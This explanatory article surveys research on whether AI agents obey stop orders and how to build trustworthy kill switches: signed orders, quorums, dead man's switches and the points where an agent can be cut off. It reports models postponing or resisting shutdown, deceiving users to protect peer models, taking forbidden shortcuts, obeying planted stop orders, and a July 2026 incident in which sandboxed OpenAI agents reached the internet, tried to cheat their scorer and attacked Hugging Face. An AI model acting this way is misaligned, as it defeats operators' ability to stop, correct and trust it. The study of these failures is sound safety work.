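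Models sometimes disobeyed an order even after the controller had confirmed that its signature was genuine. Such cases made up 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. Kimi checked one scheduled shutdown, received confirmation and postponed it anyway, because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Qwen, however, disobeyed less often on Terminal-Bench 2 when the signature had been confirmed, failing to comply in 1.8 per cent of those tests and 28.7 per cent of the rest. The check may not have caused this difference, since a model that is about to obey may also be more willing to check.

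### Real orders ignored and false orders obeyed

Every order in the main runs was genuine, so a model that stopped for anybody would have scored perfectly. GPT-5.6-Sol came close to stopping for anybody. It stopped in at least 98 per cent of tests on each set but checked the signature in only 7 to 23 per cent.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests with no signature and no way to check one. In some, they planted false stop orders in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, so stopping was a mistake. By their count, removing the check raised non-compliance on that benchmark from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from 0 to 23.0 per cent for Fable 5. These figures are not quite comparable, because only the runs without a check count empty and malformed replies as non-compliance. The table therefore counts every reply other than a stop as a failure in both sets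 of runs.

| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Did not stop for the overseer's order, no check | Planted orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
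| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |

By this count, six of the seven models still did worse without the check. DeepSeek did better without it, perhaps because it had fewer replies to get wrong.

The last column shows the other kind of error, which is obeying a stop order that didn't come from the operator. Gemini rarely ignored its operator, but anyone who could plant a stop order in its files could usually halt it. Qwen obeyed no planted orders but ignored nearly half of the real ones. Obeying a planted order is a false acceptance, and ignoring a real one is a false rejection. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents trade one error for the other when they have no way to verify an order.

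The trade-off between obeying real stop orders and ignoring planted ones looks less strict when the wording is the same. All the planted orders copied the overseer's emergency halt. Fable 5 failed to stop for 4 per cent of the real emergency halts and obeyed one of the 32 planted copies, so it evidently responded to where the order appeared as well as to its words. Half of its failures in runs without a signature check were failures to obey the token-budget warning. The samples are small, with about 50 real emergency halts and 32 planted ones for each model. The runs with a signature check included no planted orders, so nobody has measured how far the check protects a model against forgeries.

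A wider trial without a check gave 19 models the plain request to stop once on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Fifteen of the models disobeyed in 10 per cent of tasks or fewer. The other four included Qwen 3.5 9B, which disobeyed in 78 per cent, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which disobeyed in 44 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied every time.

### Unclear instructions or a drive to finish

According to Thorstad, in 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models partway through a list of maths problems that continuing would shut them down, and the three most capable got past the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A Google DeepMind team that studies how models arrive at their behaviour thought the models' instructions were a likelier cause than a survival instinct.

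The team built its own version of the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times for each of several sets of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model accepted the shutdown immediately, so a run failed if the model even briefly inspected its environment first.

| What the model was told | Accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
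| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing it takes priority over everything else, and this is how to do so | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs under the two clearest versions. All three models always complied when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

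The team also read Gemini's reasoning. When the model had advance warning and still failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of these failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that two instructions conflicted and nobody had told the model which took priority. They saw a risk of accidents but little evidence that the model was pursuing its own aims, though they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. Thorstad draws on these results and adds that one study of one harmless task is weak evidence about what a model would do in a catastrophe.

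Critics reply that an agent can resist without any wish to survive, as in Omohundro's example of a chess robot. An agent that concludes in each task that it needs to stay on will resist in most of them, even if it carries nothing over from one to the next. On this view, the 100 per cent result shows that today's models give more weight to an explicit instruction than to finishing, but not that they lack a drive to finish. A developer would also have to write a similar instruction for every other unwanted way of reaching the goal.

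A member of the team replies that the source of the goal matters. If the user supplied it, the user can also limit it in plain words, and better models should understand those limits better. A goal acquired in training would carry over from task to task and might persist despite an instruction. The critics expect the opposite trend, with longer tasks in training strengthening the drive to finish. Both accounts fit what Gemini did in the experiment, but tests on successive models with longer tasks might show which is right.

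I think the critics' point matters more to the person operating the switch, because a model that carries on to finish its task has still not stopped. But the DeepMind results suggest a simple precaution, which is to state in advance that a stop order takes priority over the task. ShutdownMod's instructions did not include this statement and listed postponing and refusing among the available replies, so ambiguity may explain some of its non-compliance too.

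The psychologist Peter J. Marshall, whose article is summarized in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, points to a larger experiment in which some resistance to shutdown persisted even after researchers told the models to put shutdown first. It is not yet clear why. Marshall also warns against comparing such a model with a rabbit fleeing a fox, because the rabbit is alive only as long as its body keeps rebuilding itself.

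*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model gives inconsistent judgements about whether a better candidate should replace an existing system. A perfectly consistent model would score 0 per cent. Most models scored well above that, and some otherwise capable ones scored 40 to 50 per cent, though a version of Sonnet scored 3.5 per cent. The bias was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better, which left the most room for argument. That pattern would fit the mild preference that the DeepMind team did not rule out.

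### When the permitted route fails

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the pressures on an agent one at a time. Its seven workplace tasks each had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Some shortcuts involved interfering with a planned shutdown or pause, and others involved taking money or computing time that belonged to someone else. Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

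The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The rate includes two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so about 18 of the 86 runs broke no rule, judging by the published differences between versions.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Vague rules raised the shortcut rate by 4.8 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical did not raise it. Use of an allowed shortcut fell by 7.6 points when it no longer helped with the task.

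These results fit a drive to finish the task better than a general drive for power or survival, since the models mostly took a shortcut when it got the job done. In 74 of the 83 cases supported by a review of the records, the model had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Reminders helped here too. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on blocked tasks, restating the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

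A stop order also blocks the official way to finish a task, and it may arrive when the agent has almost nothing left to do but submit. Operators could give the agent an approved way to save unfinished work or to report that it could not complete the task, so that it still has something permitted to do.

### Models asked to shut down other models

Companies may use one model to watch another and recommend when to stop it. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to the shutdown of another model. All seven acted to protect the other model, in some cases by deceiving the user or interfering with the shutdown. The researchers call this peer preservation.

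They suggest that the models may be copying human patterns of protecting others, which are common in the text they learned from, or may have a broader aversion to harming other agents. Either could make an AI overseer slow to report a fault. Rogelberg gives no rates, so the finding that all seven models did this doesn't show how often each one did. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class the set-up as moderately realistic and as a stress test built around the relationship between the models, so ordinary work might produce less of this behaviour.

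In another study, researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford gave agents the job of monitoring another system and switching it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026). One agent reportedly compared the shutdown to murder if it destroyed the other system's memory or identity. AOinform relies on a report in the German newspaper Bild, so the figure is second-hand and needs caution. It also counts attempts, some of which may have failed.

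If either result holds up in ordinary use, an AI overseer should not be the only one able to press the switch. A model could also pass ShutdownMod and still protect another model from shutdown, because the test covers only a model's own shutdown.

### What a test on recordings leaves out

In ShutdownMod, a model counts as stopped when it gives the right reply. The method doesn't end any process or check whether helper programs are still running. It also begins only after the order has arrived, so an agent that had talked its operator out of giving the order would score as fully compliant, as Biyani and colleagues point out. They tested only goals supplied in the instructions, and only in software work. A model with a harmful goal left over from training might behave differently.

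Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average score was 0.948 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.975 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.788 for SWE-chat. SWE-chat had scored only 0.430 without the stop order, so the order itself made the transcripts look much more like tests. But the judges also gave genuine user sessions from another collection an average of 0.807, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as realistic to them as real use.

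It is unclear whether recognising a test raises or lowers the measured rates of non-compliance. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the rates too low. Gemini's reasoning in the DeepMind experiment suggests that a model can also decide the real puzzle is to get past the shutdown, which would make them too high. The three sets show no simple pattern, since the most recognisable had the highest non-compliance and the next most recognisable had the lowest. The judges' scores also do not show what the tested models themselves recognised. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks about being in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

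Records of real use avoid this problem but have others. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems and found 698 cases (about 0.4 per cent) of deceptive, covert or otherwise unintended behaviour. The count covers far more than ignored stop orders, and it depends on which conversations reached the researchers.

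### Situations that training did not cover

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a theorem about agents in situations unlike any they met in training. Training can show only that an agent's goal produces good behaviour in the training situations. Many different goals would produce good behaviour there but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys may have learned only to collect keys.

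An invented example shows how the proof works. A robot enters a new building, where it can shut down or go to either the library or the workshop and stay there. Each step of delay cuts the value of a reward by a tenth, so a reward collected at every step forever is worth ten times the same reward collected once. Suppose the robot's goal gives 30 points for shutting down, 2 for each step in the library and 1 for each step in the workshop.

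- Shut down: 30, once
- Stay in the library: 2 × 10 = 20
- Stay in the workshop: 1 × 10 = 10

This robot shuts down. Swapping the values of shutdown and the library makes the library worth 30 × 10 = 300 and shutdown only 2, so the robot stays on. Swapping shutdown with the workshop has the same result. All three goals fit the training equally well, because the robot never entered this building during training. Every goal that leads the robot to shut down therefore has two counterparts that lead it to stay on. With *n* places where the agent can keep collecting reward, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is two thirds here and 90 per cent with nine rooms.

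Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with its training. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Finally, they assume that the agent can't reach any state it saw in training from the new situation.

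Thorstad disputes the assumption that all the goals that fit a model's training are equally likely. He gives the example of someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and comes across an unattended albino snake. They will leave it alone, even if they have never seen one before. Under the assumption, they would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away, and each additional misdeed available to them would make walking away even less likely. Large models learn general ideas such as theft, and Thorstad argues that they could similarly learn that they should honour a request to stop.

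Current measurements do not test the theorem, because they cover software work, which is familiar to these models, and the theorem concerns situations that training never covered. They do show that obedience carries over unevenly from one setting to another. Qwen failed to comply with the plain stop request in 0.2 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2 per cent on SWE-chat, although both consist of programming tasks. Even after allowing for misused replies, the gap is wide for such similar settings. The theorem's assumption is surely too pessimistic, but a developer who relied on the snake analogy would have expected the two rates to be much closer.

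Thorstad accepts one proposal from this line of work, that training should include many shutdown requests and catastrophic risks. Developers who follow it will need to reserve some wordings and settings for testing, because a model could otherwise pass the tests by learning to stop for a few familiar sentences.

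## Proving that a stop order is genuine

For a model to obey real stop orders and ignore planted ones, its operator needs a way to tell them apart that does not depend on their wording. The usual way is to require proof of who sent each order.

Some switches work well without any proof that the order is genuine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt running systems, starts with the stop button on an escalator, which anyone may press. Even so, Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. London deters pranks with fines, but a fine would do little to deter an anonymous attacker on another continent. A rival who could halt a firm's trading system at a busy moment could use that power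 to harm the firm, and a false stop would do more harm the more people relied on the system.

A switch can also require proof that nobody present can give. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. The child can see the danger, but the system has no button that works without permission. California's refinery rules offer a compromise. Any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An AI company could likewise accept alarms from anyone and require proof only for a stop order.

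### Why a password is not enough

Many agents don't even ask for a password. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent accepted a shutdown order from an impostor using its owner's name. Two other agents in the study rejected an impostor's email claiming that someone had hijacked their owner's accounts. They were right, but they had checked the claim by asking their owner through one of those accounts, a method that would have failed if the hijacking had been real.

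Suppose the clerk at the wholesaler stops the buying system with a password she shares only with the harness, the software that passes on the model's actions. Anyone who reads her message, on the network or in a log file, can reuse the password later. Encrypting the connection keeps eavesdroppers from reading the password, but whatever is at the other end still receives it. That could be a fake login page. An agent that can read its harness's files might also find the password.

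A list of passwords that each work once would prevent reuse. In the simplest version, however, the harness keeps a copy of the list, and anyone who steals that copy can use its passwords to give orders, because the same secret is used both to prove an order is genuine and to check it.

### A signed order with a fresh number

A digital signature separates the two jobs. The clerk's device holds a secret key that makes signatures, and the harness holds the matching public key, which can only check them. To stop the buying system:

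1. The clerk's device asks for a stop, and the harness replies with a random number it has not used before.
2. The device writes an order containing the name of the system, the action and the number, and signs the whole text.
3. The harness checks the signature with the public key and checks that the order contains the number it has just issued.
4. If both checks succeed, the harness crosses off the number and halts the system.

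An eavesdropper who records this exchange gains nothing from replaying it, because the harness will issue a different number next time. If the eavesdropper changes the number in the old order, the signature no longer matches the text. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, assumes that anyone without the secret key has only a negligible chance of forging a new signature. Cryptographers generally accept this assumption for well-tested methods, though nobody has proved it outright.

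The number must also be long enough that it is very unlikely to repeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses 128 random bits. After 36 trillion approvals, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

This protection works even if the method is public, because an agent that had read every line of the checking program would still lack the key. The agent could, however, sign with its own valid key and claim to be somebody else, an approach that *Who is the 'I' in AI?* considers. The remedy is a trustworthy list of which key belongs to whom. For stop orders, the list must also show who may stop which system, and the firm must delete the clerk's key from it if she loses her laptop.

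A drawback of the fresh number is that a frozen harness cannot issue one in an emergency. Biyani and colleagues did not need the harness to issue a number in their tests. Their controller signed the full text of each order along with the time and a task identifier, so the signature would not be valid for an order about another task. If a harness accepts only orders signed within, say, the last minute, an eavesdropper has very little time to replay one, but the harness needs a reliable clock.

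Replaying an old stop order does harm only if somebody has restarted the system since, but replaying an old resume order could undo an emergency halt. An operator might therefore accept a stop order with a recent timestamp but require a new, single-use number in an order to restart.

### Who checks the signature

A model that checks the signature itself can learn that a stop order is genuine and still ignore it. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, some models carried on even after the controller confirmed that an order was genuine. A model that relies on a "verified" message can also be deceived by anyone able to insert a fake one into its input. Biyani and colleagues protected their records against one version of this by ignoring any verification text that the model wrote itself.

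Perez argues that a stop order should act on the program around the model. A model can only produce a request to send an email, and a program with access to the email account has to carry it out. That program is conventional software. Once it has checked the stop order, it can close the account or cut the connection, whatever the model writes.

The harness itself then needs protection. If the agent has permission to edit files on the computer where the harness runs, it may be able to change the program that checks its stop orders or replace the public key. The harness also controls only what passes through it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that withdraws an agent's authority in a single step in a central record, but a previously approved action can still take effect at an outside service until that service has put up its own barrier.

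The check on a stop order can run on a separate device, so that it doesn't share a computer with the agent. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a design in which the model runs on its own processors, and the administrators' console reaches the supervising processors through wires that the model cannot use. This protects the check from an agent that controls its own machine, but the device is still a computer that somebody has to program and maintain. Perez recalls that in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and that they found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

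### Splitting the power to stop

Even if the signature check works perfectly, the operator still depends on the one person who holds the key. If she is asleep, nobody can give a stop order, and if a thief has her key, the thief's orders will pass the check. A quorum addresses both problems by requiring signatures from, for example, any three of five people.

A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split a secret key among five holders so that any three can recover it. Suppose the key is 7. Its owner chooses the curve y = 7 + 2x + x², which equals 7 at x = 0, and gives each holder one of its values at x = 1 to 5 (10, 15, 22, 31 and 42). Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out the key. The first three calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve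 through their two points. Real systems use far larger numbers and calculate with remainders after division by a prime.

The computer that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, which makes it a target. To avoid this, each holder can sign the order with their own key, and the checker can count the signatures. Petrie recommends this kind of quorum as a defence against key theft.

Suppose that each holder is reachable with probability 0.9, and that an attacker controls each holder's key with probability 0.05. With three of five:

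- The order can be given: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991
- The order can be forged: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012

| Holders needed | Order can be given | Order can be forged |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 90% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| All 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

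Requiring three of five holders to approve a stop order makes forgery harder than relying on a single holder, and makes it more likely that the operators can stop the system when they need to. Requiring all five makes forgery almost impossible, but the operators would be unable to stop the system two times in five.

These figures assume that the holders are independent, so that an attacker who obtains one key is no more likely to obtain another. Five colleagues who log in through the same service are not independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker has taken over that service, and with it all five keys, the chance of forgery rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent. An AI system that tries to persuade the holders creates the same problem, since an argument that convinces one of them may well convince the rest. Choosing holders from different organisations, with different equipment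 and different reasons to be sceptical, reduces these risks more than adding a sixth colleague.

In the console that Mickens and colleagues propose, any three of seven administrators can tighten the restrictions on a model, up to disconnecting it entirely, but loosening them takes five. With the same invented probabilities, the administrators could tighten the restrictions 99.98 per cent of the time and loosen them 97.4 per cent of the time. Attackers could force a needless restriction 0.38 per cent of the time and a release 0.0006 per cent of the time. To prevent a stop by persuasion, a model would have to win over five of the seven, since any three who still disagreed could give the order. The rule accepts more false stops in return for fewer false releases. That makes sense if a false stop wastes a day's work and a false release could be a disaster, but less sense for a system that runs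 a hospital's ventilators, where a false stop could kill patients.

### Permission that expires

An attacker who can't forge the clerk's signature may still be able to keep a stop order from arriving by cutting her connection. A dead man's switch addresses this by stopping the system unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. The name comes from devices such as the pedal that a train driver has to hold down. With this switch, cutting the connection stops the system, so to keep running, an agent has to obtain renewals instead of just blocking a message.

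Petrie proposes building such a switch into AI chips because an off signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place and has no internet connection. Each switch has a counter that starts at zero when the power comes on. A signed permit raises the counter, every operation lowers it by one, and the chip stops working when it reaches zero. The fresh random number suits this design because a switch that fails to issue one gets no permit and stays off.

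The operator has to decide how many missed renewals should cause a halt. Suppose the system needs one renewal a day, and one in a thousand goes astray for unrelated reasons. Halting on the first miss causes 365 × 0.001 ≈ 0.37 false halts a year. Waiting for several misses in a row makes false halts rarer but delays a real one, when the operator deliberately stops renewing:

| Halt after | False halts per year | Longest delay to a real halt |
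|---|---|---|
| 1 miss | 0.37 (about one in 3 years) | 1 day |
| 2 misses in a row | 0.00037 (about one in 2,700 years) | 2 days |
| 3 misses in a row | 0.00000037 (about one in 2.7 million years) | 3 days |

Even the false-halt rate in the first row may be too high for a large operator. A firm with 1,000 machines, each with its own daily renewal, would have about one false halt a day.

The last row is too optimistic because network failures cluster. A storm that cuts the line for four days once every ten years would alone cause 0.1 false halts a year, however reliable the connection is otherwise. Renewing every hour would reduce the longest delay after three misses to three hours, but three-hour outages are much more common than three-day ones. An operator therefore needs to know how long outages last as well as how many messages go missing.

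Petrie suggests permits that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Mickens and colleagues choose the other extreme. Their console and the supervising processors exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving the other's. That is a reasonable choice for a dangerous model in a single building. Three days is a long time to wait for a permit to expire when an agent can empty an account in a minute, so a switch with long permits can only back up a direct stop order.

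A person should also review each renewal. If a script renews the permission every night, the renewal shows only that the script is running. In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre proposes that a licensing body approve a limited amount of computing at a time. If the amounts are small, the user would need new permission almost continuously. This would give the licensing body many chances to refuse, but it could also tempt the body to automate approval.

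Whoever controls the renewals can stop everything that depends on them. Petrie points out that an attacker who destroyed all the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, so he recommends encrypted backups in several places. Each backup must also be protected from theft, because a thief with the key could issue unlimited permits.

### Objections to dead man's switches

*Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a forum post, argues that AI safety researchers have neglected these devices. Its simplest example is a mechanical timer that cuts power to a cluster of AI chips unless a person resets it. In another, a model in training loses nearly all its processing and memory if nobody with access resets the switch within a week. If the model took control and locked those people out, its rebellion would end within a week. The post also predicts that companies would accept the switches easily,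 because a company that trusts its model doesn't expect them to go off.

One commenter objected that the timer works only on equipment that has one. A hostile system could copy itself to other machines or persuade people to copy it, and developers who could rule that out would probably no longer need the switch. The author replied that cutting off 60 per cent of a model's chips in one data centre would immediately make it less capable. Doing so would not affect a copy running elsewhere.

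Another commenter worried that a person able to withhold the reset could blackmail the AI system, threatening it with shutdown unless it served that person's private ends. The author agreed that this was worth considering and mentioned possible workarounds. One would be to require a quorum, so that no single person could grant or withhold the reset. The author also conceded that a superintelligent system could get around any switch that people make, and recommended the switch for the less capable systems that precede it.

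*Exploring last resort measures for AI alignment* describes a worldwide kill switch that would unplug AI servers if humanity were dying out. It would rely on many people around the globe sending signals that they were alive. The paper lists serious problems with the idea, including that attackers could fake the trigger to use the switch as a weapon, and that unplugging the servers may be pointless once everybody is dead.

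### An AI system that runs under encryption

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes a switch for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The proposal relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without first decoding it. For example, a server could add two encrypted numbers and return an encrypted sum that only the key holder could read.

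Developers would train and run the AI system entirely on encrypted data, so that it could understand only encrypted inputs. They would split the key into shares held by several custodians, and a quorum would have to approve every question and every answer. Indistinguishability obfuscation would hide the workings of the program that combines the shares, so that nobody ever saw the whole key. If the custodians noticed dangerous behaviour, they would destroy their shares. If three of five shares were needed, destroying any three would leave the system permanently unable to read a question or give a legible answer. The custodians could do this without sending the system an order or proving who they were.

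The proposal itself lists many limits. The AI system might break the encryption, and nobody knows how capable it would have to be to do so. The custodians would have to recognise harmful answers, and their approval would slow every exchange. At a million questions a day, they would have to judge nearly twelve a second. The computing needed would also make the system uncompetitive. Hedderich, who set out the same idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to assume "god like computational budgets".

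Commenters objected that people are the weakest part of the scheme, since they have to read the decrypted answers and could be deceived by them. One added that a physical switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would do nearly the same job, and that the switch had never been the weak part. An AI system could still exploit a hardware fault, threaten enough key holders, or appear so helpful that people put it in charge.

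The author accepted the point about people and described the scheme as a marginal improvement on a physical switch, to be used alongside one. A thief who copied the encrypted model could not use it without the key, whereas an ordinary model runs on any suitable computer. The author also wanted the custodians to be anonymous, so that the system would not know whom to threaten. These replies address theft and force, but they don't help against an AI system that gives good answers until people trust it, because the answers are the one thing that has to be decrypted.

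### What exists so far

The basic parts are ordinary technology. Programs all over the internet check digital signatures, and manufacturers sell tamper-resistant boxes that store keys and release them only to a quorum. Biyani and colleagues built a working system for exchanging signed stop orders for AI agents, but tested it only on recorded tasks.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA Sentry, a reference design for hardware that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate an agent within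 milliseconds of an attempt to leave its permitted area.

Petrie's switches, the seven-administrator console and the encrypted AI system are still proposals. Petrie notes that hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to replace older ones.

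## Stopping the software, the servers and the copies

Checking a signature shows whether a stop order is genuine, but something still has to carry out the order. Many switches do this without needing a response from the AI model. They take away something the agent needs, such as its tools, passwords or electricity, so they work just as well on an agent that would have refused to stop.

### Where an operator can cut

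Suppose the wholesaler's clerk has decided to stop the buying agent. The table lists seven places where somebody could cut it off, ordered from innermost to outermost. The times are approximate and assume the firm has prepared the cutoff in advance.

| Place | Time needed | Who can do it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session (a single conversation or task) | Seconds | The agent's operator or the model's provider | The agent's other sessions |
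| The harness | Seconds | The agent's operator | Programs the agent started on other computers |
| Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) | Seconds to hours | The services that issued them | The agent, with any access nobody knew about |
| Network access | Seconds to minutes | The network's owner | Everything inside the network, and any copy outside it |
| The machines that run the model | Minutes | The provider or its cloud company | Other providers' models |
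| The data centre's power | Minutes | The data centre's owner | Every other data centre |
| The chip | Days, if a licence has to expire | Whoever issues the licence | Chips that need no licence |

Stopping one session does the least damage to other work. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The review runs alongside the work, so the agent may act before the stop arrives. The developer's software also affects what the system can block, because some methods of carrying a conversation forward let OpenAI recognise a new request as the continuation of a stopped conversation. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

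Withdrawing an agent's credentials leaves it running but makes other systems reject its requests. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works this way, so it has no effect on a service where the agent has another login. Many services also accept a token (a temporary pass) until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take another 90 actions with a 15-minute token, or another 8,640 with a one-day token.

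The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends short-lived credentials where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. An agent with few credentials is also quicker to cut off, because there are fewer to withdraw.

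An agent's model usually runs on different machines from its tools, and the harness passes text between them. Cutting that link prevents the agent from deciding what to do next, but anything it has already started continues. The NCSC included this measure in its interim advice of 20 August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately, and that stopping the AI process may not be enough. They may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication with the machines that run the model. The NCSC wants a named person or group to be responsible for each agent's activity, and suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are around to intervene.

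Cutting mains power may not shut down a data centre, because batteries and generators take over automatically. The owner has to disconnect those too, which stops the agent but also every other customer's work in the building.

### Why stopping a model does not stop an agent

A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and needs machines to run on. An agent combines a model with a harness, a set of credentials and a task. If the provider withdraws the model behind the wholesaler's agent, the harness may call another model. Developers often set up such fallbacks so that an outage at one provider doesn't interrupt their work. The agent would then keep buying with the same login and shopping list, and the provider's other customers would have lost a model they were using harmlessly.

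Blocking the agent's credentials avoids that side effect, but the firm has to find all of them. It also has to keep its control software from restarting the services it shuts down. A typical control program is set to keep a fixed number of copies of a service running, say three. If an engineer kills one, the program starts a replacement, usually within seconds. To stop the service, she has to set that number to zero, both there and wherever the firm runs a backup.

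A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them. It can close its own service, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can still run the model on their own machines. Copying a one-terabyte file over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds). Running a model of that size is harder than copying it, because the machine needs enough fast memory to hold the weights. This limits where someone could secretly run a large copy, which narrows the search for investigators.

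### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal server. They left messages for one another on that server and later found ways to reach the internet through it.

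Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were mainly looking for information about the program that scored them so they could cheat it.

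OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates and times below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | By early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know that the board existed |
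| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared server had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control | Took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
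| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual activity on internal accounts | Began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence that linked its own agents to the attack | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

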